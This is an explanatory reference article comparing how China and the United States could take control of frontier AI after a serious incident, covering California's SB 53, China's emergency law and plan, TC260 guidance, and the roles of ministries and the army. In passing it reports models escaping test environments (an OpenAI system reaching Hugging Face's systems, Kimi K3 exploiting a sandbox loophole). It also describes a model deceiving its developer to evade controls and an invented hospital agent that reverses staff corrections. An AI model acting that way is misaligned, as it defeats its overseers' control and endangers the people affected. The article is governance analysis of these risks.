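# Control of frontier AI after a serious incident: China and the United States compared

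## Serious AI incidents and who controls frontier AI today

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that train them. The leading models come from the United States, with China's some months behind. In both countries, companies, most of them private, still decide what to train, when to release it, who may use it and when to switch it off. After a serious accident, the state could take over those decisions. Officials in both countries already treat AI as a possible source of emergencies. California requires frontier developers to report incidents to its Office of Emergency Services. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

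Consolidation here means a shift of decisions about training, release, access and shutdown to fewer and more central bodies. It is asymmetric if it goes much further or faster in one country than in the other. Whether asymmetric consolidation would make the two countries race harder depends on where each starts.

### What counts as serious

A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, deaths, very large economic loss, damage to critical infrastructure, or action its operators cannot stop. Official texts give numbers for parts of this definition.

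California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has the most exact ones. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

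- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

An analysis for the California State Assembly gives the same two figures. The summary by Brookings, a Washington think tank, refers to more than fifty deaths. This overstates the threshold, because 51 serious injuries would also meet it.

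The duty to report applies to a different term, the "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event. The first is tampering with a model's weights, or stealing them, that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The third is loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Only the fourth can occur before anyone has been harmed, so many near misses would fall outside the law. The broader definition above includes them because a government may well act after a near miss. It also covers the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's software broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

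China's threshold is less precise. Zhang and colleagues think an AI catastrophe would involve at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They call this consistent with both SB 53 and the most severe tier of China's National Natural Disaster Relief Emergency Plan, but that is their own interpretation, and the plan covers natural disasters. Chinese guidelines from September 2025 grade incidents in generative AI services by four levels of severity, but Zhang and colleagues take their threshold for catastrophe from the disaster plan. Still, the two countries' figures are of the same order of magnitude, and an AI accident that killed a hundred people would count as a catastrophe by either standard. Below that level, how serious an incident looks will depend a good deal on politics.

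### Control, weights and compute

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Milder forms already occur. OpenClaw, an open-source agent (a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by itself), spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. Zhang and colleagues quote a warning from China's national computer emergency team that OpenClaw could misread an instruction and delete emails or core production data. An operator can usually shut down a program like that, but the fear is that a system could copy itself elsewhere or hide what it is doing.

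Whether anyone can shut down a model depends largely on who has its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access over the internet, so a shutdown order (a binding state instruction to stop training, serving or running a model) to that company can end the service. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer can stop offering it, but nobody can recall the copies, so a shutdown order has to reach every machine that runs one.

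The third thing a government might control is compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Legislators also use compute to measure a model's size. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold does not track ability very well, so a model can be capable enough to worry a government but too small for the law to cover. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about a seventeenth of the threshold. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25, also below the threshold.

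### The companies on each side

A few companies control frontier AI in the United States. Brookings estimates that SB 53 applies to about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. These companies do not release the weights of their best models. Some less capable models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4, have public weights, but none of these is near the top of Epoch's rankings. This makes the most capable models easier for a government to control, because a few firms hold them on servers they run or rent.

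China's industry is more crowded. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides it into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, and reports that most of them let anyone download their best models. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The Korea Times' October 2026 column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China. That number overstates how many developers a regulator would have to worry about. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that only three of the 15 models ranked by the benchmark LiveBench in autumn 2026 were Chinese.

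Chinese companies may be becoming less willing to release their model weights. Alibaba built much of its following on free weights, but *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, late November 2026) reported that the company had released its large Qwen 4 model in closed form. Several earlier Qwen models were also closed. If other Chinese companies do the same, a future shutdown order in China would leave fewer copies running outside the developers' control.

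### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap run from almost nothing to nine months, mostly because they measure different things.

Epoch AI mainly compares models using an index that combines many tests into one score. It measures a gap in months by how long ago the leading models reached the follower's current score. For instance, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so the Chinese model was roughly five months behind on that comparison. By this method, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, since January 2026. A separate Epoch AI analysis, with data to December 2025, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every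 model at the frontier in that period was American.

The two averages overlap because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but they cover different periods, and the first leaves out closed Chinese models. Neither is precise, since Epoch's uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro each span more than ten points, which is wider than the average gap.

General scores also don't show differences between skills. Hacking may be the skill that matters most for a serious incident, and the lag there looks longer. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, another Epoch analysis, the best open-weight model on cyber tasks is Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has put the lag at four to seven months, also for cyber tasks only. Tom's Hardware describes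 Epoch's six to seven months as a gap in intelligence, but it appears to be citing this same estimate, which covers only cyber tasks.

Some other measures point in opposite directions:

| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | Scores on LiveBench: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 81.1, Anthropic's model 83.4 | 3% behind, from 9% in May |
| US standards institute NIST, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, abilities taken together | About 8 months behind |
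| Artificial Analysis index, November 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 47 points against 65 |

The first row comes from Mint, the second from a report by Inc. Russia, and the third from Tom's Hardware. The Bloomberg figure should carry the least weight here because it rests on one benchmark, and a percentage of a score doesn't show how long the last few points take to gain. The Artificial Analysis figure also needs care because the company had recently changed its method in a way that set Chinese models back somewhat.

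Release dates also distort estimates of the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reviews the estimates and settles on six to seven months, then adds two because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The extra two months are ChinaTalk's own guess, though the reasoning is sound. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap between publicly released models may itself be growing towards nine months, as Chinese developers lose access to rented American chips and find it harder to train their models on the outputs of American ones. David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, had already put the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

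A reasonable estimate of the American lead in late 2026 is six to nine months, though it may be longer. This suggests that a new kind of accident is more likely to happen first at an American company, and that China could face the same danger within a year. A Korea Times column reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, similarly wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that worry Americans. This reasoning applies only to dangers that require the most advanced models. The same column says Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its sealed test environment during a cybersecurity trial, so escapes from tests are not limited to the leading models.

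### Five degrees of state control

The scale below is this reference's own. No government or institute uses it.

| Degree | What the state has | What it means for a company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Voluntary promises | It writes its own safety policy and may change it |
| 1 | Compulsory reporting | It must tell an authority about risks or incidents, but needs no consent |
| 2 | Permission before release | It must satisfy a regulator before the public gets the model |
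| 3 | Binding orders to restrict or stop | An authority can make it withdraw a model or halt training |
| 4 | State direction or ownership | Officials decide what it develops |

The lowest level of control, companies' own safety commitments, is weak in both countries. Zhang and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Of the 20 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories.

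The United States scores 1 for the rules in place before any major incident, and only because of state laws. It has no comprehensive federal AI law. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents. It also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which goes a little beyond reporting. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. Washington has still had some say over releases in practice. Axios reported in June 2026 that the Trump administration was debating how best to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

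China scores 2 on this scale. Since August 2023, public-facing AI services able to influence opinion or mobilise people have had to pass a security assessment and register with regulators before release. But Zhang and colleagues judge that the Chinese rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. A model could pass the assessment on its political content without anyone checking whether it helps to build a weapon. The requirements also apply only to public services, so they don't cover training or internal use. On catastrophic risk, China therefore leads the United States by less than one full step.

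The degrees also need not come in order. Central regulators quickly restricted OpenClaw in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, which is degree 3 in a small part of the economy, while the degree of control over the private companies that make frontier models did not change.

This scale measures how much control the state takes, but not which body takes it. At present the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, issues the rules on release, and a civilian emergency office in Sacramento receives the reports under SB 53. After a serious incident, an intelligence service or an army could take the same degree of control, with quite different consequences for secrecy and for what the models do afterwards.

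It also matters whether the state later gives the control back. A government could order a company to shut down a model for a month and then let the order lapse, or it could introduce a modest licensing rule and never repeal it. The shutdown ranks higher on the scale, but the licence may affect competition between the two countries more, because companies and their rivals plan around rules they expect to last.

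## How China's emergency system would handle an AI incident

China would handle a serious AI incident under the system it already uses for floods, factory explosions and epidemics. It has no separate emergency law for AI. A general law and a national plan determine who takes command and what they can order. Newer documents describe how AI companies should prepare, but most are advisory.

| Text | Date | Status | Role in an AI incident |
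|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response Law | 2007, revised 2024 | Binding law | Assigns command and gives governments emergency powers |
| National Emergency Response Plan | February 2025 | Binding on Party committees and governments | Puts AI security on the monitoring list and makes the CAC coordinator for network security incidents |
| TC260 guide on generative AI emergencies | September 2025 | Advisory | Advises providers on preparing for and responding to incidents |
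| AI Safety Governance Framework, 1.0 to 3.0 | 2024 to 2026 | Advisory | Describes risks and recommends controls, including ways to stop a system |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Official guidelines, with a mandatory standard in drafting | Ask developers to be able to block an agent and recover from what it did |

### Who takes command

China's legislature passed the Emergency Response Law in 2007 and revised it in June 2024. The law covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public-order incidents such as terrorism and financial shocks. AI appears in it once, as a technology that emergency services should use more.

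The law divides an emergency into four phases. During prevention and preparedness, governments write emergency plans and inspect known hazards, and every organisation must look for dangers in its own work. During monitoring and early warning, officials collect reports and issue alerts in four colours, with red the most urgent. During response and rescue, governments use their emergency powers. Recovery and reconstruction covers repairs, compensation and an inquiry into the cause.

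Officials also grade most emergencies by the harm they do and the area they affect. The National Emergency Response Plan, which the Party's Central Committee and the State Council (China's cabinet) issued in February 2025, sets a default commander for each level:

| Level | Who normally commands |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | The county's Party committee and government |
| Relatively serious | The city's |
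| Major | The province's |
| Especially major | The province's, while the Party leadership and State Council take the main decisions and can set up a national command body |

Whatever the emergency's level, the government of the county where it happens has to act first and report upwards at once. A higher-level government takes over if the county can't cope. Public-order incidents have separate grading rules.

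In an accident, natural disaster or health emergency, the government in charge can ban or limit the use of equipment, close premises and suspend business activities that could make the harm worse. It can also requisition equipment, demand information and call in people with special skills. The measures must be proportionate, and the government must lift them once the danger is under control. If a company's neglect leads to an incident of the second level or higher, the authorities can fine it up to one million yuan (roughly $140,000), a small sum for a large technology company. They can also revoke its licences and close the business, which would be a much more serious penalty.

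### Where AI fits in the national plan

The plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases among the things officials should monitor. But AI is not on the separate list of incident types that helps determine who responds.

An AI incident would therefore have to enter the system as something else. The likeliest route is through network security, data security and information security incidents, which the plan counts as accidents. The CAC coordinates the response to all of these. But if patients fall ill or die, the incident could also count as a health emergency, which belongs to the National Health Commission. If someone caused it deliberately, it could be a crime, and the Ministry of Public Security would coordinate a major case. The plan recognises that categories overlap and tells officials to analyse such cases individually. (Rivalry between these bodies is a matter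 for the next section.)

Under the plan, officials should raise the response level decisively for improbable, high-risk events outside normal experience, a provision that suits an unfamiliar AI accident rather well. However, the plan leaves the exact conditions for each response level to more specialised plans, and an official who has never seen an AI system go out of control may not recognise this as an extreme event.

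### What TC260 asks of companies

TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards, has produced the most detailed emergency guidance for AI companies. The committee adopted its guide on 15 September 2025 to help providers follow the 2023 rules on generative AI services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025). It released the guide a week later.

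The guide sorts incidents into ten categories. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) gives content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks as examples, and Zhang and colleagues add tampering with models and hidden backdoors. TC260 took the categories from an existing general standard for cybersecurity incidents. Security teams that already know the standard can therefore use the guide easily, but the categories fit less well when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions without any attacker.

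Providers then grade the incident on four levels, using criteria that include the importance of the affected services and data and the seriousness of business losses. The law has a separate set of four levels, which decide which government takes command. Only the State Council, or a department it names, can set those. A company could rate an incident as severe under the guide before any government had graded it.

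The guide uses the law's four phases. Before an incident, a provider should invest in preparedness. It should then monitor its service continuously to find problems early, preferably with automated checks on user inputs and model outputs. When an incident occurs, it should act quickly, and afterwards it should assess its response. For the response phase, Zhang and colleagues suggest measures such as suspending both public and internal access to a critically dangerous model. They also want the companies that supply computing power to watch for AI systems copying themselves.

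*TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), a note on the guide by the consultancy Trivium China, mentions cyberattacks as well as misinformation, so its headline is a little unfair to the guide. Still, the guide is built around public services and ordinary security incidents, which limits its use if the dangerous model is still inside a laboratory.

### Ways to stop an AI system

TC260's other main document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), deals more directly with loss of control. The committee released it in September 2024 and has updated it every September since, under the CAC's guidance. Even the first version included the possibility that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to a Reuters article in The Straits Times (2026).

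Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, added "preventing loss of control" to its governing principles. It also called for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations, as quoted in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). A circuit breaker halts a system automatically when something goes wrong, while one-click control lets a person halt it immediately. The framework also recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages.

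The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a more worried tone, warning that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and might outrun human prediction and control. The new version has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, describes its main controls: each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a human should approve high-risk actions. When a company retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and clear any processes still running. These steps would also matter in an emergency, because a leftover process could still log in to a hospital's systems after the agent's main program was closed.

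The framework leaves it mainly to companies to stop an AI system. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, explains that government departments concentrate on rules, standards and monitoring, while companies are to build internal procedures for discovering, locating and dealing with problems. None of this is compulsory. In ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson described the contents of version 3.0 as recommendations.

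The May 2026 guidelines on agents carry more weight because the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued them together. They name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers must improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) calls these requirements rules, while The Straits Times calls them guidelines. The Standard also reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Until that standard is in force, it is hard to say what a developer would have to do to prove that it can stop its agent.

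### An illustration: hospitals in two provinces

The following case is invented. A company in Zhejiang sells hospitals an AI agent that books operations and orders medicines. After an update, the agent starts cancelling operations and overwriting patient records in Sichuan and Shaanxi. Staff try to correct the records, but the agent changes them back. Several patients die after receiving the wrong drugs.

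The hospitals would have to contain the problem as well as they could and report it to their county governments. The counties would have to act immediately and report upward, skipping a level if necessary. The company, if it follows TC260's advice, should already have spotted the unusual activity, graded it and started its own response. It might well know before any government that the same fault was appearing in both provinces.

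Officials could be slow to grade the incident. Those in one county might see only a broken booking system in one hospital and treat it as an ordinary incident. Neither the law nor the plan gives a threshold for an AI incident, such as a number of hospitals or deaths. But the plan requires officials to immediately report anything that could become a major incident, whatever its current grade. Once someone connected the cases, the CAC would probably treat them as a network security incident, though the Health Commission would also have a claim to take charge as soon as patients died.

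The two provinces could respond jointly, or the central leadership, the only level above them, could take command. It would probably step in, given deaths in both provinces and a company based in a third. The State Council could set up a national command body with members from the relevant ministries, the provinces and, if needed, the military. The CAC would be the natural coordinator.

Officials would probably order the company to disconnect the agent from every hospital, including those with no problems so far. Their power to suspend business activities that could make the harm worse looks broad enough for such an order, which would be degree 3 on the scale of state control. They could also demand the agent's activity records and details of the update, and require the company's engineers to help. But the legal basis depends on how officials classify the incident. If they classified it as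 a public-order incident, perhaps because they suspected sabotage, a different list of powers would apply. That list lets them control equipment and electricity within a particular area but does not mention suspending a business, so they would have to rely on other laws to do that.

Some harder decisions would remain:

- Whether the company could keep training the model behind the agent. The law lets the government suspend business activities that could make the harm worse, which plainly fits a service in use. A model in training, with no customers, is a more doubtful case.
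- What to do about copies. Any hospital that runs an open-weight version on its own machines would need its own instruction. (Switching off the data centres is a separate problem.)
- How fast to disconnect. A hospital that has come to depend on the agent might not be able to find its own patient records without it. The law requires the least harmful measure that works, but officials would need technical advice within hours to know which one that was.
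- When to switch it back on. The government has to end its emergency measures once the threat is under control, but neither the law nor the plan sets a test that an AI system must pass first.

AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the research group Concordia AI, reported in late 2025 on an essay by Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Zhou wants the State Council to have explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. His proposal suggests that existing law does not clearly give it that authority. In a crisis the central leadership would probably order a halt anyway, and few Chinese companies would go to court over it. But the lack of a clear rule may delay a halt, since a provincial official might hesitate to stop an expensive training run without instructions from Beijing.

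### Is China better prepared?

The case for China's system rests mostly on its chain of command. The law already makes someone responsible at every level, so officials don't have to work out after an accident whether anyone is allowed to take charge. The emergency powers are broad and need no new legislation. Regulators quickly restricted OpenClaw in state firms and agencies, which suggests that they will act before anyone has died. China may also close some of the gaps quickly. Sheehan and Singer expect it to turn voluntary guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States.

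The case against China's system is that it does too little before an emergency. Zhang and colleagues find that China's mechanisms for reducing catastrophic risk during research and development "remain underdeveloped". China's recommended standard for generative AI services covers 31 risks, mostly to do with content, discrimination, commercial fairness, personal rights and reliability. An earlier draft, from February 2024, mentioned AI systems that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators start requiring tests for dangers of this kind. Sheehan and Singer also judge that China's binding AI rules are mainly meant to control politically sensitive content, and that China is behind the United States in testing for frontier risks.

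Chinese institutions do test AI models for more than forbidden speech. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, tested 15 Chinese coding models for risks that included misuse in cyberattacks. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, according to AI Safety in China. But the think tank gave loss of control only medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term. Official concern has grown since then. In September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance over frontier models that break out of test environments and attack outside systems, The Standard reported. Yet that same month Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division of a CAC technical centre and so has little reason to exaggerate the weakness, told state media that China still urgently needed regular professional testing of models'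 safety guardrails.

China looks better prepared for an AI accident that resembles a familiar disaster. The hospital case fits this description because people are visibly hurt in particular places and local officials have a reason to call for help. The system is weaker when the harm has no obvious location. If a model copied itself from a company's servers to rented machines in several provinces, no county would have casualties to report. The first warning would have to come from the company or its computing supplier, and current rules don't require either to test for that danger in advance.

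Zhang and colleagues propose a fairly simple fix. Regulators already require companies to register public AI services, so they could refuse registration to any company that hasn't tested for dangerous abilities and decided in advance what to do if it finds them. This would give the emergency system earlier warning, though they admit it works best for dangers that someone has thought to test for. It would also miss accidents during training or internal use, which registration doesn't cover.

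## The Party leadership, the security ministries and the army in China

Under the national emergency plan, the CAC would coordinate the response to most AI accidents, but probably only while Beijing saw the problem as technical. If an incident set off unrest, exposed state secrets or looked like the work of a foreign government, the Communist Party's leaders would treat it as political and decide who ran the response. Xi Jinping heads the most important bodies they could choose, so they could decide quickly. But the organisations beneath him want different things from the AI industry.

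### The Party's central bodies

The Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's innermost leadership, has had seven members since the 2012 Party congress. No statute sets out its emergency powers. Its authority comes from the Party's constitution and from its control over who becomes a minister, a provincial leader or a general. In an AI crisis it would care most about the Party's hold on power, which either a visible disaster or a collapse of the technology industry would damage. It would most likely set up a leading group, a Party body that gathers several ministries under one senior leader, as it did for COVID-19 in January 2020. A leading group needs no new law, and its head can overrule a minister. But the group has few staff of its own, so it depends on the ministries for information.

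The Central National Security Commission, which Xi chairs, has the strongest legal claim to lead a response. The National Security Law of 2015 puts a "central leading body for national security", meaning the commission, in charge of decisions and coordination. When a major event endangers national security, ministries and local governments must activate their emergency plans and impose controls under its direction. A formal state of emergency needs a further decision by the legislature or the State Council. The commission took an interest in AI fairly early. *China's CCP warns of AI risks*, a short news summary by Improve the News, reports that members called for stronger security governance of AI and internet data, and for a system to monitor risks and give early warning, at the commission's first meeting after the 2022 congress, in May 2023. The commission publishes very little, so outsiders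 can't tell how closely it would manage a response. It has no police or inspectors, so it would probably declare the incident a matter of national security and give the daily work to a ministry.

Two other Party commissions deal with technology. Xi also chairs the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and the CAC is its office. The CAC is therefore both a government regulator and a Party office that can speak for Xi's commission to ministries of its own rank. The Central Commission on Science and Technology, which dates from 2023, works on strategy and reform of the research system. Its office is the science ministry, which officials there now compare to the White House's science policy office, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* The commission would want to protect research programmes from a broad shutdown and might supply scientists to diagnose the fault,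 but it is unlikely to lead the response.

### The ministries

The CAC would start with the most relevant powers. It enforces the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on generative AI, and it can make a company suspend a public service. It can also call on two technical bodies that sit under it, TC260 and the national computer emergency centre (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Its likely first move would be to suspend the service, have app stores remove it and, because it also polices online speech, limit discussion of the incident. It would have less power over a model still inside a laboratory.

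The industry ministry has a different interest because its job is to make Chinese industry grow. It leads on industrial uses of AI and co-signs the CAC's AI rules. Sheehan explains that its subordinate institutes, which write standards and test systems, do much of the technical work behind those rules. The CAC would need the institutes' engineers, and the ministry could ask in return that the order cover only one model or one type of agent, so that factories using other systems could keep running.

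The Ministry of Public Security handles law enforcement in AI regulation. It has police in every county and could reach a company's servers and staff sooner than any other national body. Officers would treat the incident as a possible crime, so they would seal equipment, copy records and question engineers. That could preserve evidence, but it might also slow the people best able to stop the system.

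The MSS, China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service, would want to lead the investigation once anyone suspected foreign involvement. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, counts cyberattacks by foreign spy organisations on government bodies or critical infrastructure as espionage. It lets state security officers enter premises, inspect electronic devices and seize property. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work. An investigation led by the MSS would be far more secret than one led by the CAC, and the company's engineers might not be free to warn other developers about what had gone wrong.

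China also has an AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its leaders include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, both of whom have warned about catastrophic risks. It is not an emergency service and cannot give orders. When the association was new, Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered its influence inside China uncertain. Its members could influence decisions in a crisis if the leadership asked them how dangerous a model was.

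### Xi's statements on AI emergencies

Xi has asked for an emergency system for AI at least twice, first on 25 April 2025 at a study session of the Politburo, the larger leadership body from which the Standing Committee comes. In CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, he calls for systems of "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". The session was the Politburo's first on AI since 2018. Most of the official summary covered self-reliance, advanced chips and the spread of AI through industry, and one paragraph covered the risks.

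Part of that paragraph was new, and ChinaTalk noticed that its wording resembled documents from the AI safety institute, which had proposed early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Xue Lan had also lectured the Politburo on emergency management in 2019. So the people who worry about extreme risks appear to have had some influence on the wording, though similar phrases are weak evidence of what Xi was thinking.

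The second statement came on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) repeated the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and added that these should ensure that AI is "always under human control". In the same passage, he objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI, a complaint aimed at American technology restrictions. Near the end of the speech, he said that measures against loss of control had to keep up with the technology.

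It is debatable how much can be inferred from the phrase "human control". Carnegie Endowment (2024) points out that Chinese leaders had long promised to keep AI "controllable", and that the context suggested they meant national security and control by the Chinese state. An expert committee of the science ministry used the stronger wording about human control in September 2021, and Xi used it himself five years later. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats the Shanghai speech as a sign that Beijing would cooperate on AI risk. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, so it has reason to hope for such cooperation. A commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), added that keeping AI controllable did not mean shackling it.

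The two statements would make it politically safer for an official to act in a crisis, because it would be hard to accuse a regulator of overreacting to a loss of control after Xi had told everyone to prevent it. But neither statement names the body that should run the emergency system, so each ministry can cite Xi in support of its own claim to run it.

### Chen Yixin's essay

On 13 September 2026 the head of the MSS, Chen Yixin, set out his ministry's view in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine managed by the CAC. Chen knows emergency command at first hand, since in February 2020 Beijing sent him to Wuhan as deputy head of the central leadership's team there. The finance site JRJ reproduced his list of six risks:

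- Political security. Hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict.
- Cyberattacks. AI makes it faster and cheaper to find software flaws and build malicious programs.
- Espionage and leaks. Foreign agencies use AI to gather data, and Chinese users send sensitive material to foreign AI products.
- Monopoly. Countries with a lead in AI use export controls, standards and closed models to hold others back.
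- Social governance. Biased or opaque systems make it hard to assign responsibility, and the law is falling behind.
- War. AI has moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, for which he cited the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

Under the second risk, Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He wrote that they mark a new stage in which finding flaws becomes an industrial process, attack and defence run automatically and AI fights AI, and he considered this a serious danger to China's critical infrastructure. He also warned that attackers could take remote control of devices through open-source agents such as OpenClaw, which Chinese users call the "lobster".

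The six risks do not include loss of control. Each involves a foreign rival, a careless or malicious user, or a failure of ordinary regulation. Bloomberg's report, carried by Business Standard as *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), notes that Chen saw the dangers mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry. He ignored the calls from Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, though Bloomberg found no sign that his essay was timed to answer them. If Chen's ministry led the response to an unexplained AI failure, it would probably look for foreign involvement first. That would be sensible after a real attack, but it could waste the first hours if the model had escaped from its developer.

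Chen's first remedy was stronger Party leadership, including Party control of the internet and data, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. He also wanted closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews and a platform to supervise AI security and give early warning, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Whoever ran that platform would hear about incidents first, which would give them an early advantage in any contest over command. Chen also asked for laws that cover research and development, which the present rules on public services leave out. A foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reported.

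Chen also calls AI a strategic industry and wants to mobilise the whole nation's resources behind it (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translated by David Cowhig, 2026), so none of this amounts to a plan to restrain Chinese AI. An MSS with more say over frontier AI might therefore tighten access and secrecy without slowing development.

### The army

The PLA takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and no civilian minister can command the PLA. Its main digital units have also answered directly to the commission since April 2024, when Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and electronic warfare since the end of 2015. Three smaller forces replaced it. The Information Support Force runs and defends military networks, the Cyberspace Force carries out cyber operations, and the Aerospace Force handles space.

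In past emergencies the army has mostly provided labour and specialist skills. Under regulations from 2005, the civilian government leads the rescue and assigns the tasks, while officers command their own troops. After the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, more than 100,000 soldiers and armed police joined a relief effort under a headquarters led by the premier. After the Tianjin explosion of 2015, over 200 chemical-defence soldiers helped test for and clear up toxic chemicals. In Wuhan in 2020, more than 4,000 military medical staff treated patients, and some of them ran Huoshenshan, a hospital that civilian crews had built in about ten days.

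An AI emergency could call for the same kind of help. Military specialists might trace a program that was spreading through civilian networks, or repair a power company's systems. But the Cyberspace Force would be reluctant to show civilians everything it can do, and the Information Support Force would have to protect military networks first. A civilian commander therefore could not count on getting the army's best specialists immediately.

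Taking over a company's models or laboratory would be a much bigger step, and there is little evidence that the PLA would try it. Its clearest legal route is the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010. If China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is under threat, the legislature's Standing Committee can order full or partial mobilisation. The state can then requisition civilian property and put telecommunications and information networks under special control. The army states what it needs, but local governments carry out the requisition. The law is poorly suited to an AI accident that involves no foreign enemy.

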